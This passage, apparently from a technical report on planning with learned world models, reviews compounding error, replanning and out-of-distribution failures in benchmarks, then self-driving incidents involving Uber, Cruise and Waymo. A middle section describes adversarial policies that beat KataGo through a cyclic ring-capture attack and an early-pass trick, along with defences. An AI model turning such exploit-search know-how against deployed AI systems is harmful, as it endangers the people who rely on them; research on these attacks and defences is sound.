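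MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), which Janner and colleagues published in 2019, shortens the imagined trajectories without changing the discount factor. The model starts from a state the agent has actually visited and predicts only a few steps ahead. A model-free learner then trains on many of these fragments. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of going wrong, 95% of five-step fragments contain no errors, compared with 37% of 100-step ones. Because the fragments start from states throughout the recorded data, learned values can still carry information about later rewards back from one fragment to another.

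The best planning horizon may also differ from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a method that learns how much error the model accumulates around each state and sets the horizon accordingly. The method learned policies more efficiently than both the model-based and model-free baselines.

Short predictions remain common. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) builds on TD-MPC2, a 2024 algorithm that predicts only three steps ahead, adds a learned estimate of the value of later steps, and replans after every action. At each decision, TD-MPC2 tries 512 action sequences in each of six rounds, which takes 9,216 predictions. Dream-MPC starts with five sequences from a trained policy and improves them by following the gradient of the predicted value, which takes 15 predictions. On 24 simulated control tasks, Dream-MPC improved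 on the underlying policy and could beat TD-MPC2's larger search.

With γ = 0.99, however, the first three steps carry only about 3% of the total weight. Nearly all of a plan's score therefore comes from the learned value, which can also be wrong. Spieler and Behnke cite recent evidence that TD-MPC2 overestimates values, and they subtract a penalty where several value estimates disagree. Similarly, a mail robot with no recorded falls could make excellent three-step predictions but assign far too high a value to the top of the stairs.

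### When replanning is enough

Replanning also limits compounding error, because each new plan starts from an observed state. It helps less when the old plan is still good. According to the analysis in *AdaReP* (2026), the loss from following an old plan grows with the prediction error since the last replanning and with how strongly the dynamics amplify small deviations. AdaReP estimates both and replans only when necessary. In 50 trials on a physical robot, this cut planner queries by more than 80%. Task performance stayed about the same across the paper's experiments.

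Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, measured how much replanning contributes to success. They used two published models, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, which compress camera images into an internal state and predict how actions change it. The planner scores action sequences by how close their predicted final state is to the internal state for a goal image. In PointMaze the agent moves a ball through a maze, in Push-T it pushes a T-shaped block into place, and in Wall it goes through a door into another room. The table gives JEPA-WM's success rates over 144 episodes per task, using a small search that scores 320 sequences per plan and a large one that scores 9,000.

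| Task | Search | One plan | Replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | small | 61.8% | 89.6% |
| PointMaze | large | 77.1% | 91.0% |
| Push-T | small | 12.5% | 36.1% |
| Push-T | large | 67.4% | 68.1% |
| Wall | small | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| Wall | large | 73.6% | 87.5% |

Replanning made up for many bad choices, but it made little difference on Push-T with the large search. When Zhang and Li gave replanning and a single plan the same total amount of search on that task, the single plan had 70 successes and replanning had 52.

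In these tasks, the agent can usually undo a bad move, for example by rolling the ball back. But suppose the mail robot is driving at 2 metres per second down a narrow corridor that ends in a staircase. In its model, the floor is dry, and the robot can slow down by 1 metre per second every second and stop within 2 metres. It starts to brake 3 metres from the stairs. But the floor is waxed, which makes the brakes half as effective, so the robot needs 4 metres. If it replans ten times a second, it can notice the problem after a tenth of a second. By then it has 2.8 metres left and needs 3.8, so every available plan takes it over the edge, at about 1 metre per second.

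More frequent replanning would not have helped, because the robot was already committed by the time it first braked. Replanning can contain an error only if the agent notices the error while a safe action is still available. The success rate of a single plan is therefore the more informative of Zhang and Li's two figures for decisions that commit the agent.

Replanning can also create problems if the planner scores steps that the agent never carries out. Suppose a robot plans six steps ahead, scores each plan only by where it ends, and replans after every two steps. If the goal is four steps away, waiting for two steps and then driving there scores as well as driving there at once. The robot may then choose to wait each time it replans and never set off.

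Vesessook and Yang studied this kind of mismatch, which can make a usable model look bad, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (ICML machine-learning conference, 2026). Judging plans by the predicted state at the end of the executed part restored performance on Push-T and on TwoRoom, a navigation task. Adding up costs along the whole path helped substantially on a broader set of tasks.

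Neither change was enough when the direct route to the goal was misleading. On a version of TwoRoom with a distant door, planning with the best single score succeeded in only 26.5% of cases. A planner that set intermediate targets for a local controller succeeded in 78.8% to 92.7%, although a simpler method that retrieved the nearest recorded example also did well. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) describes a similar failure. An agent that minimised the distance to the goal in the model's internal state stopped near a wall. The agent went through the doorway and reached the goal when the score was instead based on which states can be reached from which others.

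### More accurate models, worse decisions

A planner's loss depends on the model's errors about only two policies, the best one and the chosen one. But training usually minimises the average prediction error over all recorded transitions, most of which may be irrelevant to the choice between those policies.

Suppose the mail robot's model covers 1,000 combinations of state and action, and only one of them involves the stairs. Model A is perfect except that its fall risk is 0.5% instead of 1%. Model B has the correct fall risk, but for each of the other 999 combinations it misplaces 1% of the probability, in ways that only affect where in a corridor the robot will stand. Model B's average error is about 2,000 times as large as model A's, but only model B leads to the right route.

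Lambert and colleagues called this problem *objective mismatch* in 2020. According to Zhang and Li's summary of that work, the likelihood a model assigned to the actual next state was only inconsistently related to the reward an agent earned with it. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated two-legged animal run. Lutter and colleagues' finding that a coarser model worked better for getting a ball into a cup is another example.

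*VPFlow* (2026) trained one version of a model to predict its own next internal state and another to predict value. The first had lower prediction error but led to worse planning. In a task with images of a cube, the first version's error fell almost to zero because it had learned an internal state that was trivial to predict, and the agent never reached the goal. This is an extreme case, because VPFlow lacks the safeguards that similar models use to prevent this.

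When planning fails, researchers can find the faulty part of the system by replacing parts of it with ground truth. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) does this by scoring plans with a learned model, the real simulator, or the learned model followed by the simulator for the most promising 30%. Zhang and Li ran every candidate sequence in the simulator to check whether the planner had ranked them correctly. They measured the planner's regret on a scale from 0, for always picking the best candidate, to 1, for picking at random. In PointMaze and Push-T, regret rose from between 0.3 and 0.4 in the first round of the search to about 0.6 in the last. By then, the search had discarded the obviously bad plans, and the score was poor at distinguishing the similar ones that remained.

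Zhang and Li then replaced the predicted final state with the one each sequence had actually led to. In PointMaze, JEPA-WM's regret fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so inaccurate predictions were the main problem. In Push-T, it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, because closeness to the goal image was a poor measure of success there even with perfect predictions. They also trained a new scoring function for each task. Both ranked a fixed set of candidates better than the original score did, but neither made the agent succeed more often.

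## What happens in situations the model was never trained on?

Most of the experiments so far tested a model in the environment its training data came from. In an unfamiliar situation, a model may represent its observations incorrectly, or represent them correctly and then predict badly. Even a planner with an exact model of the dynamics can fail there, because it still has to estimate the value of the states where its search stops.

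### Small visual changes

In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested three learned models on Push-T, the block-pushing task that Zhang and Li also used. DINO-WM compresses camera images with a pretrained, general-purpose image network. LeWM and PLDM learn the compression from the task's own data. The training data were recordings of an expert.

For each trial, the researchers picked two moments 25 steps apart in a recording, placed the agent in the first and gave it an image of the second as its goal. The planner scored 9,000 candidate sequences, and the agent carried out all 25 steps of a plan before planning again. It had at most 50 steps to reach the goal. Under familiar conditions, LeWM succeeded in 94% of trials, DINO-WM in 92% and PLDM in 78%.

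Maes and colleagues then compared four levels of unfamiliarity:

- expert recordings from the training data;
- expert recordings held back from training;
- recordings of an agent that moved at random;
- recordings of random movement in which colours, shapes, sizes and the background had changed too.

Maes and colleagues ran 256 trials per level for both LeWM and PLDM. Prediction error rose as conditions became less familiar, but at any one level the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so a plan's prediction error was a poor guide to whether it would work. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs, rather than the size of the prediction error, cause the failures. Their plots don't quite establish that, because one small error at the moment of contact, as with the ball and the cup, could ruin a plan and barely change the average.

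In another test, they changed one feature at a time, using starts and goals from the recordings of random movement. The table gives some of the success rates.

| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Agent's colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Block's colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Agent's size | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Agent's shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |
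| Block's shape | 12% | 14% | 8% |

A new background colour doesn't affect how the block slides, so the failure must come from how the model turns the image into an internal state, or from what it predicts when that state is unfamiliar. LeWM still did well on backgrounds close to the original white and on green ones, possibly because the target marker in the training images is green.

Much of the drop in success came from taking starts and goals from random movement, before any colour was changed. This alone cut LeWM's success rate from 94% to 50.8% and DINO-WM's from 92% to 20%. Also changing the colour of the agent or the block barely lowered DINO-WM's rate further. All the rates with a changed feature are multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 trials each, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

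TD-MPC2, the algorithm that Dream-MPC builds on, succeeded in 12% of trials even under familiar conditions. It had learned from the expert's recordings alone, and the actions it chose soon led to internal states unlike any in the data. On a set of other control tasks where it could collect its own data, the same implementation matched or beat a standard model-free method.

### Strong agents with weak models

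Even an agent that collects its own data may end up with a mostly unreliable world model. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied five agents that alternate between playing, updating their world model with the new data and improving their policy inside the model. They trained each agent, froze its world model, and then used the agent's own learning procedure to train a new policy from scratch inside that model. The table gives the average score margin over 20 real games, which can range from −21 to 21 because the first player to reach 21 points wins.

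| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the original agents beat the computer opponent easily, but every new policy lost badly. STORM's new policy lost all 20 games without scoring a point. Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 26 Atari games for every agent except DIAMOND, which required too much compute. The new policies did worse than the original agents in 22 games for TWISTER and Simulus, 23 for DreamerV3 and all 26 for STORM. The researchers trained each original agent only once, so the individual scores are uncertain, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be luck.

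To find out what was wrong with the models, the researchers let an independent controller, trained in real Pong, play inside each of them. The ball vanished or turned around in mid-flight, a paddle disappeared, or a paddle did not respond to its controls. The same models had produced games that looked consistent when the agents' original policies were playing.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the training loop may not need a model that works for other policies, because each round of real play corrects the model around the current policy's behavior, which is enough to improve that policy a little. They tested this by freezing the models partway through training while the policies kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was less affected, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM showed no steady trend, so the explanation is at best part of the answer. A new policy also has plenty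 of time to find exploits in a frozen model, and no real games expose them.

The result weakens one of the main arguments for world models, which is that an agent can reuse them for new tasks. A mail robot that has delivered reliably for a year may have an accurate model of its usual routes and a poor one of everything else, and no one could tell this from its delivery record.

The ball in Pong covers only a few pixels, so a model can lose it with little effect on its average image error. Lu and colleagues therefore added a penalty for errors in the part of the image that contains the ball, and retrained the models on a fixed set of recordings. In a test that used the same learning procedure for all five models, the penalty improved the average margin by 5.8 to 12 points for every model except STORM, which stayed at −21. The best average was still only −1.0. The gains are probably slightly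 too high because the researchers chose among three penalty strengths based on results from the same test, which risks the optimizer's curse. The method also requires someone to know in advance that the ball is what matters.

### Exact rules and wrong judgements

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plans with the exact rules of the game, so its model is accurate even in unfamiliar positions. It searches a tree of possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest promising moves and estimate the chance of winning from each position it reaches. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. The network learned from games that KataGo played against itself, so it got little training on positions that rarely occur in them.

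Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this attack with a hard-coded rule and trained a new attacker, which found what they call the *cyclic attack*.

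In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group with some of the attacker's own stones inside. The attacker then surrounds and captures the ring, which decides the game. Humans can easily see the danger and defend against it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the threat only one move before the capture.

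| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker loses to amateurs, and training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

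More search helps, but the search relies on the same network to choose which continuations to explore. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search is unlikely to examine the moves that capture it. By the time the search finds the capture, it may be too late to save the ring. Similarly, the mail robot started to brake too late on a waxed floor.

The weakness extends beyond one program. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot on a public server.

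As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before, although many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. Ordinary opponents almost never produce the position. That rarity is somewhat reassuring for a planner that nobody is trying to exploit, such as a robot in an empty building. It doesn't protect a planner from people who gain from its mistakes, because they can search for the rare situation and then bring it about.

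### Attempts to defend KataGo

From December 2022, 0.08% of the practice games in KataGo's training run started from positions with a cyclic attack under way. The existing attacker soon became almost useless, winning none of 50 games in one test against a network from May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against defended networks. After that, it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

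Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied this defence and two others. One used nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives the win rates of newly trained attackers when the defender used 65,536 visits per move.

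| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large rings. The transformer failed too, so the weakness isn't specific to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program only faces an opponent with the same weaknesses.

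The nine-round version lost only a few per cent of its games to attackers it had trained against. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits, but only 4% when the defender searched more deeply, using 4,096 visits. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the cyclic attack, with a ring of a different size or different stones inside it. People find all of these about equally easy to handle, but the network had to learn each one separately. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. An attacker using this trick won 91% of games against a December 2023 network that used 512 visits.

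*ResTNet* (2024), which combines convolutional and transformer layers, substantially reduced a cyclic attacker's success rate from an average of about 70%. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable on a set of positions from the original attack. A fixed set is an easier test than an attacker that trains against the new network.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match after months of studying the program, according to the Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He had a two-stone handicap, and before the match he called beating an AI in an even game "currently impossible", according to International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. The attackers of 2022 and 2024 won without a handicap, although they were far weaker players than Shin. KataGo's strength against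 good opponents is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against an opponent that looks for its errors.

### Broader training

The Go experiments also give some grounds for optimism. KataGo learned to resist almost every attack it was trained against, and this training took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much. If training covered enough kinds of situation, few would remain unfamiliar.

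Some models can also handle harder versions of situations they were trained on. *Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) presents Agima, a single model that proposes an action, generates an image of the result and uses that image to choose the next action. One test was Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a wrong push can trap a box and make the puzzle unsolvable. After training on puzzles with two boxes, Agima solved 40% of puzzles with four boxes, although it saw the real board only once every five moves. A version trained to choose actions without generating images of their results solved 2%.

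When the researchers replaced Agima's predicted images with blank ones, its success rate on the four-box Sokoban puzzles fell to 1%. Replacing the predicted images with the true ones raised success only to 43%, so prediction was no longer the main obstacle in Sokoban. In Pacman, true images raised success from 37% to 81%, so prediction errors still lowered success considerably there. When Agima could not see the real board during a plan, success fell to 19% in Sokoban and 6% in Pacman.

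Agima, which had trained on two-box puzzles, could also learn to compare complete plans before acting. On two-box puzzles designed to punish irreversible mistakes, this raised its success rate from 22% to 60%. On four-box puzzles of the same kind, the rate fell from 27% to 24%.

The best-known attempt at broad training for physical robots is Meta's V-JEPA 2. Zidan and colleagues list it among the models that turn large-scale pretraining into simulators for robot planning. Assran and colleagues, who described it in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), first trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, which contains no record of a robot's actions. They then used less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to train a version that also takes the robot's actions as input. This version planned for arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the data. It picked up an object and put it in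 the right place in 80% of trials with a cup and 65% with a box.

These are good results for rooms the model had never seen, but the conditions were favourable. The robot received images of intermediate goals as well as the final one. The model was sensitive to the camera's position, and the researchers tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked well. A dropped cup also does little harm, but a failure rate of 20% to 35% would be far too high for the mail robot on the stairs.

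Broad visual training alone is not enough for planning in unfamiliar situations. DINO-WM's image network was trained on many kinds of scene, but its model of how actions move the block was trained only on the expert's recordings. The system performed poorly when the starts and goals came from random movement.

### What robustness to many changes requires

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must have learned if it does well under a wide range of changes to its environment. They describe the environment as a network of variables in which some cause others. A *shift* is an intervention on this network, such as fixing a variable at some value or changing how it responds to its causes. Shifts can also be mixed at random. The agent receives information about the shift and chooses a policy. Its *regret* is how far that policy falls short of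 the best one for the shift.

The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- The agent's decision affects its reward directly, without changing the other variables that the reward depends on.
- No single decision is best under every shift.
- The agent has low regret under all of the shifts considered, not just under typical ones.

In almost all environments of this kind, an agent with zero regret must have learned the true causal model of everything that influences its reward. The exceptions require exact coincidences among the probabilities. If the regret is small but not zero, the agent's behaviour still determines an approximate causal model, whose error grows at most in proportion to the regret. This model may miss weak causal links.

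The proof recovers the agent's model from the points at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose that on a single trip, success by the stairs is worth 10 to the mail robot and the long way is worth 6. The robot should then avoid the stairs once the chance of a fall passes 40%. Suppose also that it falls whenever the stairs are slippery, and that only wax makes them slippery. Someone tells the robot the chance that the cleaners waxed the stairs. If it switches to the long way when that chance passes 50%, it must be acting as if waxed stairs are slippery 80% of the time, because 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If waxed stairs really are slippery 80% of the time and the robot may have a regret of up to 0.5 per trip, it could switch anywhere between 44% and 56%. An observer would then infer that the robot treats waxed stairs as slippery between 71% and 91% of the time.

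Passive data, which record what happened without anyone deliberately changing the circumstances, can leave a model unable to separate two possible causes. Suppose the cleaners only wax the stairs at night, when the lights are off. The records show falls on dark, waxed stairs and none on bright, dry ones. One model attributes the falls to the wax and another to the dark, where the camera works poorly. Both fit the records perfectly, but they make different predictions for waxed stairs in daylight, and records from more nights of the same kind would not show which is right. A robot that handles changes in both wax and light well must have some other information, such as a trial with the lights on or a designer's knowledge of wax. Recording the robot's own actions isn't enough, because its choice of route doesn't vary the wax and the light separately.

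The theorem does not directly cover most planners in this report. Its first assumption holds for a bet on the weather, which doesn't affect the rain, but not for a robot whose moves change where it will be next. An agent that only needs to handle a few kinds of shift may also need less than a full causal model. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse: an accurate causal model is enough to find a low-regret policy. This assumes that the agent can work out the best decision from the model. KataGo has the exact rules of Go but can't work out the best move from them, so it depends on a network that misjudges rings.

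The Push-T results fit the argument about passive data. If every training image has the same white background, the data can't show that the background's colour doesn't affect how the block moves. Recordings with many different backgrounds would show this, but the same approach works for other features only if someone thinks to vary them.

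## How have self-driving cars planned in unusual road situations?

A self-driving car that plans badly in an unfamiliar situation can kill someone, so investigators and regulators look closely at what went wrong. Their documents often show which part of the system failed. In some cases the car did not recognise what was in front of it, or wrongly predicted what another road user would do. In others the planner had the wrong priorities, or the people who were supposed to help answered wrongly or too late.

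### From sensors to a trajectory

A car's own motion is fairly easy to predict, so most of the difficulty lies in predicting everyone else's. Uber's test system of 2018 is a well-documented example, thanks to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents in the United States. Uber's system worked in four steps:

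- Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, detected an object.
- The software classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
- It predicted possible paths for the object from its class and its past movement. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to follow the lane.
- If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the planner changed the car's speed or steering.

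The system then repeated these steps with new measurements, which is a form of replanning.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

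| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
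| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of her movement and usually treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would follow the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. A few successive positions would have shown that she was walking steadily towards the car's path, but the software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had continually classified them as a pedestrian.

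The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because the company feared that false alarms would cause dangerous manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Because it was too late for that, the software sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph.

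By a rough estimate from the NTSB's figures, the car lost its last chance to stop between 2.6 and 1.5 seconds before impact. Under Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake, a car at that speed needs about 42 metres to stop. The car was about 50 metres from the point of impact at 2.6 seconds and less than 30 metres away at 1.5 seconds. Its software made an accurate prediction only after the car could no longer stop in time.

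Uber relied on a human operator as a backup, but she had been looking at her phone. The software did not alert her when the one-second delay began. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its classification changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe, not prevent it.

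### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Five years later, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the event from two reports Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and one from the engineering firm Exponent.

On 2 October 2023, a woman crossed a self-driving Cruise car's lane against the signal and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. While she was still in the Cruise car's lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its learned model correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. A human-driven Nissan was approaching her in the next lane. The Cruise software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, but it did not account for the possibility that they might hit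 each other. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

According to Exponent, the Cruise car could still have avoided the woman by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. It sent the command to brake about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent also found that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman and the Nissan, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Koopman's timeline shows that the software dropped its track of her two seconds before the impact and recognised her only intermittently after that, so this finding applies only to the earlier part of the event.

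The car then stopped, but its software had classified the collision as a side impact, so it planned to pull over to a stable stop out of the way of traffic, which the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. The car also had a location error and did not recognize that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, it drove on with the woman underneath.

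The car dragged her for 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because one of its wheels was slipping; otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Her lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a side impact, but the car chose it using the same picture of its surroundings that had just turned out to be wrong. Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for approval from remote staff, since it had recently tracked a pedestrian and then lost her. Exponent found no hardware or software faults in the narrow sense, so repairing broken components would not have prevented the dragging.

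California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one of the DMV's reasons was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash.

### Waymo and school buses

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, now provides more than half a million robotaxi trips a week. Its best-explained failure involves school buses, which drivers must stop for when their red lights are flashing.

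In the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced its cars' failure to wait for stopped school buses to a software release of 20 August 2025. The release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The cars also had an older rule to avoid getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on while the bus was still loading or unloading. The older rule had not caused this behaviour before, so the failure came from combining it with the new prediction method.

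NHTSA investigated an incident in which a Waymo car stopped, then drove around the front of a school bus and passed close to students getting off. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. It updated all affected cars in November 2025 so that waiting for a school bus takes precedence over getting out of the way, and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

The incidents continued, and at least one had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

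A planner could treat such an answer as evidence instead of a final decision. Suppose the car estimates a 90% chance that the signals are active, and remote agents are wrong 2% of the time, whether or not the signals are active. After a "No", Bayes' rule still gives about a 16% chance that the signals are active, which is far too high for driving past children. The car would do better to wait or ask a second agent.

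NHTSA has since opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether the 2025 fix was adequate. *NHTSA Investigates If Waymo Robotaxis Are Still Running School Bus Stop Signs* (Chen, 2026) says it began on 6 November 2026. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police can only issue a citation if someone notices the violation.

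### Too many requests for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it could proceed, and the blackout caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Waymo told a California regulator that cars wait until a staff member answers, and that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

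During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to company data cited in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026). The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that someone had to retrieve a car manually in at least 63 cases and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo said its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". San Francisco had reports of three events that directly affected the fire department, but warned that its records were incomplete.

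Remote help can quickly become overloaded when a common cause makes many cars need it at once. Suppose 800 cars each need help once an hour, and each request takes an agent one minute. About 13 agents are then busy at any time, so a staff of 30 has plenty of spare capacity. If a blackout makes every car need help after each ten minutes of driving, the 30 agents can still answer only 30 requests a minute, which keeps 300 cars moving. The other 500 are stuck for about 17 minutes at a time. Theorems about agents that ask a mentor for help, which a later section covers, generally assume that the mentor is available.

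Outside experts initially suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that poor handling of the queue could have worsened the delays, since some stalled cars were blocking others and needed help in the right order. Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, according to Fortune (2025).

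Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This adds a variable that was missing from the cars' model of the situation. It should also reduce requests, but it makes safety depend more on the cars' own decisions.

### Floods and construction zones

Remote help doesn't explain every failure. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. So its perception worked at least in part, but its response was wrong. Waymo left the report's field for the cause blank. The software might have underestimated the depth, for example, or given too much weight to the danger of stopping on a fast road.

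That same day, Waymo began keeping its cars off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This can work without improving the cars' planning, but Waymo has to know where the floods will be. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

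Freeway construction zones caused trouble in the same months. In Phoenix, Waymo reviewed six events in April in which its cars had driven past signs for closed ramps. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the May events to the cars wrongly prioritising other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. Fixing the first fault requires changing how the cars rank dangers, while fixing the second requires better perception.

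Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and changed both. The update also made cars slow down when they detect a possible construction zone, which helps even when recognition is uncertain. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered another construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and banned them from all California freeways on 11 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets too.

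Neither Waymo nor the DMV has published a technical cause for the November incidents. The update may have failed in the kind of situation it was meant to handle, or the new construction zone may have differed from the earlier ones in a way that affected the software. The second possibility would resemble KataGo's vulnerability to new versions of the cyclic attack.

### A good average with bad exceptions

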